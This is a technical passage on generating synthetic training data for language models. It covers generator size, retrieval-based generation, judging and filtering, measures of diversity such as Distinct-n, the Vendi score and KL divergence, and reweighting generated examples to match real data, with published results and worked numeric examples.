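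The size of the generator mattered less once the prompt was good. With descriptions alone, the average score on intents ranged from 79.8 with Llama-3 8B to 85.1 with Gemma-3 27B. With seeds, descriptions and a judge, the scores for all four generators were between 87.3 and 88.7. On topics, the best score with Llama-3 8B was 75.1, higher than the best with Gemma-3 27B, 72.2. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* likewise found that generators larger than about 8 billion parameters don't necessarily produce better pretraining data. Size still mattered for Welsh, where the full strategy scored 71.9 on intents with Gemma-3 4B and 80.3 with Llama-3 70B. A small generator may be too weak in Welsh for a better prompt to make up the difference.

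### Starting from documents

If the generator has too little information about a subject, the prompt can supply it. CRAFT, a method from Ziegler and colleagues, starts from 8 or 32 hand-written examples of a task, each with a source text. It searches 383 million documents from the web, Wikipedia and similar collections for the ones most similar to the examples. Mistral 7B Instruct then turns each retrieved document into a training example, such as a multiple-choice biology question. The documents supply most of the facts, and the generator mainly puts them into the task's format.

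The student was the base version of Mistral 7B. When it was trained on 25,000 generated examples instead of only the 32 hand-written ones, its accuracy rose from 65.7 to 80.4 in biology, from 39.1 to 48.0 in medicine and from 55.3 to 62.1 on commonsense questions. In biology, a student trained on 1,192 real examples from the benchmark's own training set reached 92.7. The wording of those examples overlapped considerably with that of the test questions, while the generated examples hardly overlapped with them. On four other biology tests, the two students were about level, averaging 65.8 with real examples and 66.5 with generated ones. The real examples' advantage was therefore largely specific to their own benchmark, but it would still matter to a team whose future inputs resemble its real examples.

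Ziegler and colleagues also compared CRAFT with Self-Instruct, in which a model invents new examples from the seeds alone. CRAFT did better on every task with either 5,000 or 25,000 examples, except on commonsense questions with 25,000. Its results also depended less on who or what had written the seeds.

Retrieval can run out of suitable documents, however. On a recipe-writing task, larger training sets made the student worse. A judge preferred the training answers to those of Llama-3 8B in about 40% of cases for sets of 100 or 500 examples, but in only 30% for the set of 25,000. The search had apparently started returning less relevant pages.

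Even good documents can yield poor questions. In *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026) generated questions and answers from German statutes. A single general prompt to GPT-4 produced mostly recall questions, such as which provision governs the inheritance of possession. A second pipeline used separate prompts for four levels of difficulty: the content of a clause, a client's question in everyday language, a short scenario, and a case that involves several sections of the law. For a clause on inheritance, the scenario might involve a friend of the deceased who takes valuables from the flat before the heir arrives.

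Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39.2% of open questions on the German Civil Code correctly. Fine-tuning on the single-prompt data lowered this to 37.6%, while fine-tuning on the graded data raised it to 59.2%. On questions about legal documents from the web, its score fell from 43.0% to 35.4% with the single-prompt data and rose to 55.4% with the graded data. GPT-4.1 marked these answers. On multiple-choice questions, which don't need a model to mark them, the graded data added only four to five points. Only the graded pipeline included a reviewer model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts.

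*MetaSynth* (2025) reports a similar result for continued pretraining. Mistral-7B got worse when it trained on text generated with a fixed template prompt, even though the template included varying real examples and earlier outputs.

For domains with few labels and few documents, *PANGEA* (Lee, Nam and colleagues, 2025) uses general-purpose data unrelated to the domain to make the generated examples more varied. A model first writes a profile of the domain. It uses the profile to extract a structured outline from each general example, then combines the outline with a real domain example to write a new one in the domain's format. Lee and colleagues report that this produces more varied and better examples than generating from a few seed examples alone, and that the method was effective on school mathematics, medical exams and financial questions.

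Borrowed content can also produce nonsense. In a talk on PANGEA, Lee showed how an earlier method, DataTune, had turned a puzzle about two planets, Sarahn and Timon, into a medical exam question. The planets became patients with the same names, one with "shifting" symptoms and one with stable ones, and the student had to say whose inflammation was worse. The question has the right format but tests no medical knowledge. Rewriting may not always be necessary, either. More recently, *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* found that general examples with written-out reasoning can help in a specialised domain without being rewritten or carefully selected.

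### What a judge can and cannot repair

How much a judge helps depends on the generator. In the experiments by Anikina and colleagues, adding a judge when generating from target-language seeds raised the scores of students trained on Gemma-3 4B's output by about three points on each task. With Llama-3 70B, the scores changed by less than 0.3 points. Each model judged its own sentences, and Llama-3 70B rejected only 1% to 3% of them, while Gemma-3 4B rejected 7% to 24%. A low rejection rate can therefore mean either good writing or lenient judging. In Welsh, Llama-3 70B rejected 2.1% of its intent sentences, yet the student scored 11 points below one trained on real data. Most of that shortfall must come from sentences the judge accepted, or from kinds of sentence the generator never wrote.

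Bhattacharjee and colleagues found the same pattern with questions and answers generated from contracts, medical abstracts and Wikipedia. They checked each sample for general quality and for whether the source passage supported the answer. With a 1.7-billion-parameter generator, filtering raised the student's ROUGE-L score from 0.523 to 0.539. With an 8-billion-parameter generator, filtering raised it only from 0.573 to 0.576. Switching to the larger generator without filtering helped about three times as much as filtering the smaller one's output. The team had also planted errors in 20% of the samples, which should have made filtering look more useful than it normally is.

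The two checks rejected mostly different examples. Only about 30% of all rejected examples failed both, so a single overall score would miss many errors. Even a strict judge misses some errors. *DKL* (2026) used Llama 3.1 70B to rate question-and-answer pairs from 1 to 10 and discarded every pair rated below 10. This removed about 71% of the pairs that people had marked as ill-formed and shrank the two datasets by 26% and 32%.

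Smaller models can do some of the judging. *FineInstructions* (2026) used a judge with 3.8 billion parameters, which also caught malformed questions, as well as answers that the source document didn't support. Judging can also begin before an example is finished. The method in *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) checks a problem first and then the partial solution, and saves compute by stopping generation when either looks bad.

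Stricter filtering isn't always better, because it leaves fewer examples. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on growing shares of a dataset, starting with the highest-rated answers. This generally beat random selection. Performance rose at first, fell as lower-rated answers were added, and recovered once the set was large enough. *FLAMES* (2025) found that, for mathematics problems and a fixed generation budget, covering more problems mattered more than keeping only those with reliable solutions. A likely reason is that the hardest problems have the least reliable solutions, so a strict filter removes the examples a student model could learn most from.

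Some systems try to repair rejected examples. The library by Bhattacharjee and colleagues diagnoses why an example failed and rewrites it to fix that fault. This recovered 32.5% of rejected examples, compared with 24.9% when the generator just tried again. The repaired examples still come from the same source passages, so they add few new kinds of content.

The reviewer in the German law study could only remove question-and-answer pairs, not add them. It cut 31,777 pairs to 23,905, mostly by removing repetitive questions at the two easiest levels, and kept all 441 that involved several sections of the law. The generator produced those 441 only because one of the four prompts asked for them. Lee makes the same point about methods that select for variety: "You cannot select diverse samples if they do not exist." If a generator never writes requests the way people in north Wales talk to their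 phones, a judge can't add them, so the team would have to collect some and use them as seeds.

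## How varied the generated examples should be

Variety helps when it covers more of what real users ask for. If a student model is being trained to manage a calendar, a hundred requests to cancel the same lunch would teach it little more than ten would. Adding requests about recipes and football scores would make the examples more varied, but no more useful for that task.

The ratings example gives a rough idea of what repetition costs. It treated the M generated ratings as independent. Suppose instead that every pair of them has a correlation ρ, because the generator keeps imagining the same few customers. Their average is then only as precise as the average of

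M / (1 + (M−1)ρ)

independent ratings. With ρ = 0.1, 100 generated ratings are worth about nine, and no number of them is worth more than ten. More variety lowers ρ and therefore the chance error. It does not by itself reduce the bias b, and ratings from people who would never use the shop could increase it.

### Counting repeated word sequences

The simplest measures of variety count words. Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences in a text divided by the total number of n-word sequences. For example, "cancel my lunch with Nia" and "cancel my lunch with Tom" each contain four two-word sequences, for a total of eight. Three of them ("cancel my", "my lunch" and "lunch with") occur in both sentences, so only five are different, and Distinct-2 is 5/8, or 0.63. It would be 1 if no sequence were repeated.

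The measure does not reflect meaning. "Scrap tomorrow's meal, Nia can't come" shares no two-word sequence with the first sentence, so that pair scores a perfect 1 even though both requests cancel the same lunch. The jumble "Nia my with lunch cancel" would also score 1 when paired with the first sentence.

Distinct-n also falls as a dataset grows, because common phrases recur. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, describe vocabulary growth with Heaps' law, V = K × n^β, where V is the number of different words in a text of n words, K is a constant and β is usually below 1. If β were 0.5, four times as much text would contain only twice as many different words, and Distinct-1 would halve. Scores are therefore comparable only between datasets of similar size. Schaffelder and Gatt also found that vocabulary grows much more slowly in generated text than in human text.

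### Comparing meanings

Other measures compare the embeddings of the examples, which represent their meaning. The simplest is the average distance between all pairs of examples. The Vendi score, which Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2024) use in *Data Diversity as Implicit Regularization*, estimates how many truly different examples a set contains. It starts from a table of similarities between all examples, divides the table by the number of examples and computes its eigenvalues λ, which add up to 1. The score is

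exp(−Σ λ ln λ).

For two sentences with similarity c, the eigenvalues are (1+c)/2 and (1−c)/2. If the sentences have nothing in common, the score is 2. If their similarity is 0.9, the score is 1.22, so the second sentence adds about a fifth of an example.

Examples can look varied without varying much in meaning. When Ba and colleagues altered training photographs for an image classifier, variety in the pixels didn't match variety in the embeddings, and only alterations that increased variety in the embeddings improved accuracy. Havrilla, Dai and colleagues (2024) warn in *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data* that embeddings can miss features that matter in a particular field. A team can instead choose which features to count, such as the types of event mentioned, but a person or model then has to label every example for those features.

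*Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (Davidson, Seguin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between global and local diversity. In a set of cat pictures, global diversity means covering the breeds, colours and settings, and local diversity means having several different pictures of, say, a red cat on a couch. The paper's system, Simula, first has a model list the relevant factors and divide each into finer categories, then generates examples for combinations of categories. With 200 combinations, a set of 100 examples can cover at most half of them, while a set of 800 can include four examples of each. If the model leaves big wild cats out of the categories, Simula will never generate a lion.

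None of these measures predicts a student's performance well on its own. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) compared 112 ways of using the model OLMo-7B to generate training examples for detectors of unwanted behaviour such as sycophancy. Scores that included a measure of variety predicted the detectors' performance more consistently than scores without one, but no correlation exceeded 0.49. In *Less is Enough*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) also consider text-based measures weak signals. They look inside a language model for features that the existing examples don't activate, then generate examples that activate them.

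### Seven levels of variety

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025) claim in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* that moderate variety is best. They used two English datasets. NarrativeQA contains questions and answers about long stories. ROCStories contains five-sentence stories, and the student model has to write the fifth sentence given the first four. GPT-4o generated new examples for both datasets, using real ones as seeds.

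For each dataset, Zhu and colleagues built seven generated sets of equal size but increasing variety. In question answering, GPT-4o wrote 30 new questions about each document. For the less varied sets, the team replaced some or all of these with paraphrases in groups of five. The least varied set had six questions per document, each in five wordings, and the most varied had 30 separate questions. In the story task, each prompt included a topic from a list of 20 to 10,000. The team measured variety with Distinct-5.

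It also measured how far each set was from the real data, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(x) is the share of type x in the real data and q(x) its share in the generated data, one version of the KL divergence is

Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)).

Suppose 80% of real requests are commands and 20% are polite questions. If the generated requests are half and half, the divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or 0.19. If only 20% of them are commands, it is 0.83. The divergence is zero when the shares match, and infinite when the generator never produces a type that occurs in the real data.

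| Level | Paraphrases per 30 questions | KL, questions | Story topics | KL, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (least varied) | 30 | 0.0057 | 20 | 2.45 |
| 1 | 25 | 0.0078 | 100 | 2.51 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.0089 | 300 | 2.57 |
| 3 | 15 | 0.0088 | 1,000 | 2.79 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.0111 | 3,000 | 2.78 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.0095 | 6,000 | 2.76 |
| 6 (most varied) | 0 | 0.0099 | 10,000 | 3.02 |

Zhu and colleagues don't explain which features of the text they compared or how they estimated the divergence, so the numbers are useful mainly for comparing with each other. The generated questions are close to the real ones at every level. The generated stories are far from the real ones, and the gap grows as the number of topics rises.

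The topics may be one reason. The prompt for them specified maximum diversity in genre, era, perspective and tone, and they include "Demon King", "Massacre" and "Aliens". A longer list of such topics probably makes the stories less like the plain, everyday ones in ROCStories.

The students were GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The team scored all three by their test loss on real examples.

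The first experiment trained students on generated data alone, using about 32,000 question-and-answer pairs or 30,000 stories. Loss generally fell as variety rose, in both tasks and for all three students, but it was always higher than with the same number of real examples. For questions, a lack of variety could explain the gap, since even the most varied generated set was less varied than the real one and covered only a small part of its range. It can't explain the gap for stories, because the generated stories were more varied than the real ones and covered their whole range. Ashok and May (2024) also found generated data that was as varied as human data but less useful.

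In the second experiment, generated examples from the most varied set replaced a growing share of the real ones, while the training set stayed at about 22,000 question-and-answer pairs or 20,000 stories. Loss rose steadily with the share replaced, and even 10% raised it. The replacements made the question set less varied and the story set more varied, so the student did worse whether variety fell or rose.

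The third experiment is closest to what a team with few labels would face. It added generated examples from levels 1, 3 and 5 to 2,204 real question-and-answer pairs or 2,000 real stories. In question answering, adding more generated pairs lowered the loss, although the 1B student got worse when the generated share was around 80%. Less varied pairs worked better, especially for that student. In story completion, loss rose as the generated share grew.

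### Is moderate variety best?

Zhu and colleagues conclude from these results that moderately varied generated data helps when labels are scarce and there is little distribution shift, while highly varied data does harm. The first claim fits the question-answering results reasonably well, but the second is much less certain.

Generated examples helped in question answering, where they were close to the real data and less varied, but did harm in story completion, where they were far from the real data and more varied. Because the tasks differ, and variety and distance from the real data both change between them, this comparison can't show which caused the harm. Comparisons within the story task have the same problem, because the KL divergence from the real stories rises from 2.45 to 3.02 as the number of topics grows. If anything, the first experiment counts against the claim that variety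 does harm, since the student models improved as the stories became more varied, even though the stories also moved further from the real ones.

A cleaner test would vary the number of topics but use only topics that occur in real stories. Another would first correct the shift, using methods covered in the next section, and then vary the diversity.

A follow-up by Zhu and colleagues provides better evidence for a middle level of variety. They repeated the first experiment with only 5 to 25 question-and-answer pairs per document, and the 1B student first improved and then got worse as variety increased. The shift was small at every level, so it is less likely to explain this result. But the 124M student got worse throughout. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to small models' difficulty with long texts, which makes varied questions about those texts even harder to learn. The best level may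 therefore depend on the student. The follow-up results are also hard to reconcile with the first experiment, in which more variety helped students of both sizes.

There may be another reason the less varied additions did better in the third experiment. According to the description of the method, the paraphrased questions are real ones from NarrativeQA. If so, a less varied set also contains more human-written content, which may have helped instead.

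The third experiment is also limited in what it can show about scarce labels, because its generated examples came from the earlier experiments, where GPT-4o drew its seeds from the larger real datasets. A team with only 2,000 stories could use only those as seeds.

The training sets also grew as the share of generated examples rose. When 80% of the examples are generated, the set is five times as large as the real part alone, so three passes through it involve five times as much training. Zhu and colleagues suggest that adding similar questions works like training for longer. By their account, this helped the 124M student, which fits data slowly, but caused the 8B student to overfit when 60% or 80% of the pairs were generated. The experiment had no control in which the real pairs were repeated until the set was equally large, which would have tested this explanation.

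Adding examples to a set also distorts the measure of its variety. Zhu and colleagues saw Distinct-5 fall as they added more question-and-answer pairs, and took this as a sign that the new pairs resembled the old ones. Some of that fall would have happened with real pairs too, because phrases repeat more often as any text gets longer.

Finally, the story task measures test loss rather than accuracy. The loss depends on how much probability the student gives to the one ending that a person wrote, although many other endings would be equally good. The generated endings differed noticeably in length from the real ones. A student that learned to write endings of a different length would have a higher loss even if readers liked its endings just as much. A difference in style might matter less for a classifier with ten fixed intents.

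In the experiments, sets with more distinct content usually trained a better student model than sets padded with paraphrases, given the same generator and number of examples. Even highly varied generated stories were less useful than real ones. The experiments don't show that a team should limit variety that matches its task.

### Variety that covers the real data

The disagreement is partly about what "varied" means. Distinct-5 rises when a generator writes about aliens, whether or not aliens appear in the real stories. Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, instead measure variety against a reference set by splitting the Wasserstein distance between the generated and reference sets into two parts.

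The first part is the average distance from each generated example to the nearest reference example. It is small if everything in the generated set resembles something in the reference set. The second part is the additional distance when the generated examples have to be spread over all the reference examples in the right proportions. It is large if the generated set keeps returning to the same few. Each part is divided by κ, the average distance between two randomly drawn reference examples, and converted to a score between 0 and 1:

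fidelity = exp(−first part/κ), diversity = exp(−second part/κ).

Imagine that meaning is a position on a line and that the reference set has one example at 0 and another at 1, so that κ is 0.5. Three generated sets of two examples then score as follows:

| Positions of the generated examples | Fidelity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 and 1.1 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 0 and 5 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

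The first set is repetitive. The second covers both reference examples with a slight shift. The third is the most spread out, but under this definition the excess lowers its fidelity without raising its diversity, so a set cannot be too diverse.

Wang and colleagues tested the scores on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with about 7,400 training examples. They made seven training sets, using between 0.1% and 10% of the problems as seeds and having GPT-4.1 write variations on them. To keep the sets about the same size, they generated 999 variations per seed for the smallest share of seeds and 9 for the largest. GPT-5.2 wrote the solutions. They then trained a Llama 3.2 student with 1 billion parameters on each set.

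Across the seven sets, the diversity score correlated at 0.97 with the student's accuracy on real test problems. Fidelity correlated at −0.67 with accuracy, which could be due to chance with only seven sets. There was no sign that accuracy peaked at a middle level of diversity. Accuracy was highest with an eighth set that used every training problem as a seed once, and the student trained on it outperformed one trained on the original human-written problems and solutions.

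The correlation doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because the number of human-written seeds rose with it, from about 7 to about 740. More seeds add more real information about what school problems are like. Wang and colleagues argue that variety matters more than simply including real problems, since the student trained on the eighth set beat the one trained on the original data. But that set also had new solutions by GPT-5.2, and clearer solutions could explain the student's lead. For a team with seven problems, generating a thousand variations on each is a poor substitute for collecting more seeds.

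This experiment used a generated reference set so that differences in style between human and generated text wouldn't affect the scores. High fidelity here means closeness to other generated problems, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a shift away from human writing would hurt performance.

Images give a similar result when the real data is held fixed. *Understanding Trade offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data* (2025) started from 128 real images and trained object detectors. It kept the number of generated images constant while increasing the variety of prompts and layouts used to generate them, up to a different prompt or layout for every image. The gain over real data alone grew as the variety increased.

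Ba and colleagues also combine variety with closeness to the real data. They started with about 3,000 tweets labelled as complaints or not, had GPT-4o write more, and trained BERT on mixtures of real and generated tweets. They multiplied each mixture's Vendi score, a measure of variety, by its similarity to the original data, and the product correlated with accuracy at 0.72. This supports combining the two measures but doesn't show what variety contributes alone. With rule-based changes such as deleting or swapping words, too much variety lowered accuracy.

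### Asking for variety in the prompt

A generator has no memory of earlier batches. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) points out that it therefore keeps repeating its most likely ideas, and that a higher temperature changes the wording without controlling which ideas appear. Organisers of paid online writing tasks had the same problem with human contributors, so they developed instructions to elicit more varied sentences.

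Cegin, Pecher and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of diversity incentives on sample diversity and downstream model performance*, tried three of these instructions on language models. All start from a first round of ordinary paraphrases:

- Taboo words: the prompt forbids the three words most typical of the label so far, such as "cancel", "delete" and "calendar".
- Hints: the prompt includes the most unusual paraphrases of the same seed as examples.
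- Chaining: the most unusual paraphrases become the seeds for the second round.

Five generators, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B, paraphrased sentences from six datasets of news, sentiment and intents. Each time, they started with six seed sentences per label and wrote five paraphrases of each per round. The student models were BERT-large and Mistral 7B. The baseline was two rounds of ordinary paraphrasing, so the sets were about the same size.

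Taboo words increased the number of different words in all 30 combinations of generator and dataset, but the increase was only about 2% to 10% and was not statistically significant. They didn't reliably improve the fine-tuned models. BERT did significantly better in one combination and significantly worse in three, and Mistral did better in nine and worse in two.

Hints increased the number of different three-word sequences in only 10 of the 30 combinations, yet models trained on the examples generated with hints performed best. With hints, Mistral's average accuracy rose in 25 combinations, significantly in 14, and its results varied less between runs. Its relative gains ranged from 1% to 11%. BERT gained at most 2.5%, and few of its gains were significant. Chaining made little difference, and combining hints with taboo words did worse than using one of them alone.

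Lexical variety therefore didn't predict accuracy. One likely reason is that banning "cancel" pushes the generator towards wordings that few users would choose, such as "strike my lunch from the schedule". The method also selects taboo words for a whole label, so they may be irrelevant to a particular seed. Hints give the generator examples of unusual but acceptable sentences. When Cegin and colleagues replaced these unusual paraphrases with random ones, average accuracy was lower in 27 of 30 combinations for Mistral and 29 of 30 for BERT, though most of the differences were not individually significant.

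These experiments all concern paraphrases, so the incentives can increase only what Davidson and colleagues call local diversity. To increase global diversity, a prompt has to name new events, times and reasons, or include new documents. The experiments also used generators from 2023, and newer ones may follow a taboo list more sensibly.

### One generator or several

Using several generators is another way to get variety, since different models tend to produce different text. Schaffelder and Gatt tested this with Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 instructions with human-written answers. They replaced those answers with answers from either a single Llama 3.1 model or a mixture of four models of similar size, including Qwen and Gemma, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 students with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

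They used perplexity to measure how well the students predicted human-written answers. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token (a word or part of a word), so lower is better. Students trained on the mixture had lower perplexity than both the students trained on one model's answers and the same Llama models before fine-tuning. With answers from one model, the 8B student became worse than before fine-tuning and the 70B student stayed about the same.

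Mixing generators also kept the students' own writing from narrowing. The original 8B model gave its own answers an average perplexity of 1.30. The average was lower, at 1.26, for answers by the student trained on one source, meaning they were more predictable. It was 1.38 for the student trained on four sources, still far below the 2.68 for the student trained on human answers.

The experiment doesn't show that the number of generators caused the difference. The single source was always a Llama model, and in the main comparisons it was the student itself before fine-tuning, so it added no outside information. The mixture included text from three other models. A set written entirely by Qwen might have done as well as the mixture. Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that they couldn't separate the effect of having several sources from that of mixing different styles. They also measured the predictability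 and variety of text, not accuracy on a task with scarce labels.

*One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026) generated social media comments with several models and used them to train an emotion classifier. With a small amount of human data plus the generated comments, the classifier performed nearly as well as with the full set of human data. This shows that such comments can be useful, but not how much using several generators contributed. To find out, a team could give each generator the same seeds and prompt, and compare the mixture with an equally large set from the best single generator.

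### When the test data are unfamiliar

The value of variety also depends on where the student will be used. Havrilla and colleagues reviewed studies of training data for language and image models and concluded that example quality matters most when test data resemble the training data, while diversity matters most when they don't.

Fan and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers on generated pictures. According to the review, classifiers trained on pictures that were easy to recognise but similar to one another did well on ImageNet, the benchmark the pictures imitated. More varied pictures were often of lower quality, but classifiers trained on them did better on images from other sources. Bukharin and Zhao (2024) found something similar when they selected examples for training chat models. More variety didn't improve the average score on a familiar benchmark, but it helped with the hardest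 questions.

Training on more types of task seems to help more than training on more examples of each. On Supernatural Instructions, a collection of over 1,600 types of task, models trained on more types did better on new ones, while going beyond 64 examples per type made little difference. The benefit of variety may be smaller for a voice assistant with ten fixed intents, which has to handle new phrasings but not new tasks.

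On familiar data, selecting for variety can work less well than selecting for difficulty. *Data-Efficient Curation for Multimodal Reasoning under Fixed Training Protocols* (2026) selected training examples from existing collections of problems with text and images. On one collection, choosing problems of suitable difficulty gave a score of 46.4, balancing the examples across clusters of similar content gave 45.3, and combining the difficulty filter with a rule that excluded certain topics gave 44.4. Because the examples were not generated, the result is little evidence about a generator that keeps repeating itself.

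If all ten seeds for one of the Welsh assistant's intents come from office workers in Cardiff, more varied generated requests could help it understand new users, such as farmers in Gwynedd, provided that some of the requests resemble how those farmers speak. A test set from the same office workers would show little of this benefit, and could even lead the team to discard examples that later users need.

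## Matching the generated examples to the real data

A generated set can differ from the real one in its inputs (covariate shift), its label shares (label shift) and its labelling rule (concept shift). All three could affect the Welsh voice assistant. Real users say "cancel Nia", but the generator writes longer, more formal requests such as "Could you please cancel my lunch with Nia tomorrow?" The team generated 100 requests for each of ten intents, but real users may ask about the weather twenty times as often as they delete a calendar entry. The generator may also label "push my dentist back a week" as a deletion, although the people who labelled the real data count it as a change.

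Running the same prompt for longer fixes none of these mismatches. The team can correct the label shares by generating more weather requests, and it can make the inputs more like the real data by using better seeds or discarding unrealistic requests. But generating more data can't fix a wrong labelling rule, because every new example follows the same rule.

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) prove a version of this for linear models in *Training-Aware Target Coverage for Synthetic Data Selection*. Suppose the real data contains no requests about recurring events. The generator may be applying the right rule to such requests, or the right rule may be different and the generated labels wrong by exactly that difference. The generated labels fit both explanations equally well, and only real labels for recurring events can show which is true.

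The same theory gives a best amount of generated data, which is again 33 or 13 for the shop's ratings. To test how labels affect that amount, Ba and colleagues used models of varying accuracy to label a fixed pool of CIFAR-10 photographs. As the labels got worse, the best number of photographs to add fell, and an estimate from a labelled real sample followed it closely. A rule based only on the photographs always gave the whole pool as the best amount.

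### Maximum mean discrepancy

To match two sets, a team needs a measure of how far apart they are. Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares two sets of embeddings. It uses a kernel k, a function that gives a high value to two similar embeddings and a low value to two dissimilar ones. *A Kernel Approach to Multivariate Generalized Gammas Convolutions* (2026) gives its square as

MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)],

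where X and X′ are two random real examples, Y and Y′ are two random generated ones, and E means the average. If real requests have an average similarity of 0.6 to each other, generated ones 0.9, and a real and a generated one 0.5, then MMD² is 0.6 + 0.9 − 1.0 = 0.5. If both sets come from the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the result is zero.

*Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives an equivalent definition, which explains the name. The measure is the largest difference between a function's average over one set and its average over the other, among all functions in a class that the kernel defines. The function with the largest difference captures whatever separates the sets most, which might be politeness or length.

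The distance between generated and real text means little alone, because it depends on the kernel and the embeddings. One baseline is the distance between two real datasets. *LM-mixup* (2025) compared generated low-quality text with real text from Yahoo Answers and Reddit, and found that the generated text was mostly no further from the real text than the two real sources were from each other. A team with only one real dataset could split it in half and use the distance between the halves as the baseline.

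MMD between input embeddings also doesn't depend on the labels, so swapping half the labels in a generated set would leave its MMD from the real set unchanged. A small distance doesn't guarantee a useful set either. *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* (2026) found that larger distances were associated with larger gains where real data was scarcest.

### Reweighting by label

Suppose 10% of the messages a company receives are complaints, but half of its 1,000 generated messages are. The company can correct this in training by multiplying the loss on each generated message by a weight, equal to its label's share of the real messages divided by that label's share of the generated ones. Complaints get a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and other messages get 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The 500 generated complaints then count as 100 messages and the other 500 count as 900.

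Uneven weights reduce the effective sample size, which is commonly estimated as (Σw)²/Σw². Here that is 1,000²/1,640, or about 610. If the company can still generate messages, it would do better to generate 100 complaints and 900 others than to reweight. The right shares also depend on the metric. Macro F1 counts complaints as much as everything else, so a student model may score better on it if complaints keep more weight than their real share.

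The correction assumes that generated complaints resemble real ones. To adjust for differences in the inputs, *RAG-VisualRec* (2025) trains a simple classifier to tell human-written plot summaries from generated ones, then uses its predictions to weight the generated summaries. If the two sets are equally large and the classifier gives a generated summary a 20% chance of being human-written, that summary's weight is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. At 80%, the weight is 4. The method caps extreme weights so that a few summaries can't dominate training.

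*Closed Loop Dynamic Driving Data Mixture for Real-Synthetic Co-Training* (2026) describes a related method for driving scenes. The method reduces the embeddings to 16 dimensions, estimates how densely real and generated scenes occupy each region, and keeps the generated scenes with the highest ratio of real to generated density. As with a judge, neither method can add anything the generator left out.

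### Weighting by two models' opinions of the label

Kuo, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM-Generated Data Are Equal*, use weights to correct the labelling rule. Their method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a model on a small real set. It estimates P′(y|x), the probability of label y for text x under the real rule.
2. Fine-tune another model on the generated set. It estimates Q(y|x), the probability under the generator's rule.
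3. Give each generated example the weight P′(y|x)/Q(y|x), using its own label as y.
4. Train the student on the generated set, multiplying each example's loss by its weight.

A generator might label the invented headline "Firm closes two plants to cut costs" negative, while an investor might read it as good news. If the real-data model gives "negative" a probability of 0.3 and the generated-data model gives it 0.9, the example gets a weight of 0.3/0.9, or about 0.33. An example whose label gets 0.9 from the real-data model and 0.6 from the generated-data model has a weight of 1.5.

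The reason this works is a cancellation. Over many generated examples, the weighted loss averages to

Σₓ Q(x) Σᵧ Q(y|x) × [P(y|x)/Q(y|x)] × loss = Σₓ Q(x) Σᵧ P(y|x) × loss.

The real labelling rule P(y|x) replaces the generator's rule Q(y|x), but Q(x), the distribution of generated texts, remains. Kuo and colleagues assume that a careful prompt, such as one telling the generator to write as a journalist, has already made the texts realistic.

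Another version uses changing weights, dividing by the student's own current probability instead of Q(y|x), so an example loses weight as the student learns it. This version needs no second model of the generated data. On the financial task it took 372 seconds in total, compared with 733 for fixed weights and 333 for no weights.

The tasks were the sentiment of financial news, irony in tweets, and whether two sentences are paraphrases. The small real sets had 242, 200 and 408 examples. GPT-3.5 generated 10,012, 3,000 and 3,005 examples, with eight real ones in its prompt, for a total of $38.74. The students were BERT models, with these accuracies:

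| Training data | Financial sentiment | Irony | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small real set | 78.1 | 62.5 | 73.2 |
| Generated, no weights | 77.4 | 76.9 | 72.0 |
| Generated, fixed weights | 82.1 | 81.9 | 75.8 |
| Generated, changing weights | 82.7 | 78.4 | 75.8 |
| Full real training set | 84.7 | 68.8 | 80.9 |

Without weights, training on thousands of generated examples worked slightly worse than training on a few hundred real ones on two of the three tasks. With weights, it worked better on all three. The results for irony detection are odd, since even unweighted generated tweets beat the full set of 2,862 real ones by eight points.

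A weakness of the method is that the real-data model has to learn the rule from scarce data. On irony, that model was right only 62.5% of the time, yet fixed weights based on its predictions still raised the student's accuracy by five points. Kuo and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't need an accurate real-data model. In a separate test, they swapped some labels at random in the real training sets and duplicated other examples. The examples with swapped labels received lower weights on average, which supports the idea that the weights help identify bad labels.

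But a weak model can also be consistently wrong. If the 242 financial sentences include no plant closures, its predictions about closures are guesses, and the weights will pass those guesses on to the student. The other model scores the same examples it was trained on, so it may give nearly all of their labels a probability close to 1. The weight is then close to the real-data model's probability. A version that used only that probability scored 81.4 on financial sentiment and 74.7 on paraphrases, which was most of the gain on those tasks.

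The small real set also supplied the prompt examples, the training data for the real-data model and the basis for choosing the best version of each student. The reported accuracies are the best of four runs, so differences of a point or two are uncertain. The main comparison doesn't include a student trained on the real and generated examples together, although combining them is the simplest way to use 242 real labels.

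Other methods score generated examples by how they affect the model's results on real data. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) learns how much weight to give each example to improve the student model's results on real validation data. The learned weights beat equal weights in all three test environments, while adding generated conversations without weights was unreliable.

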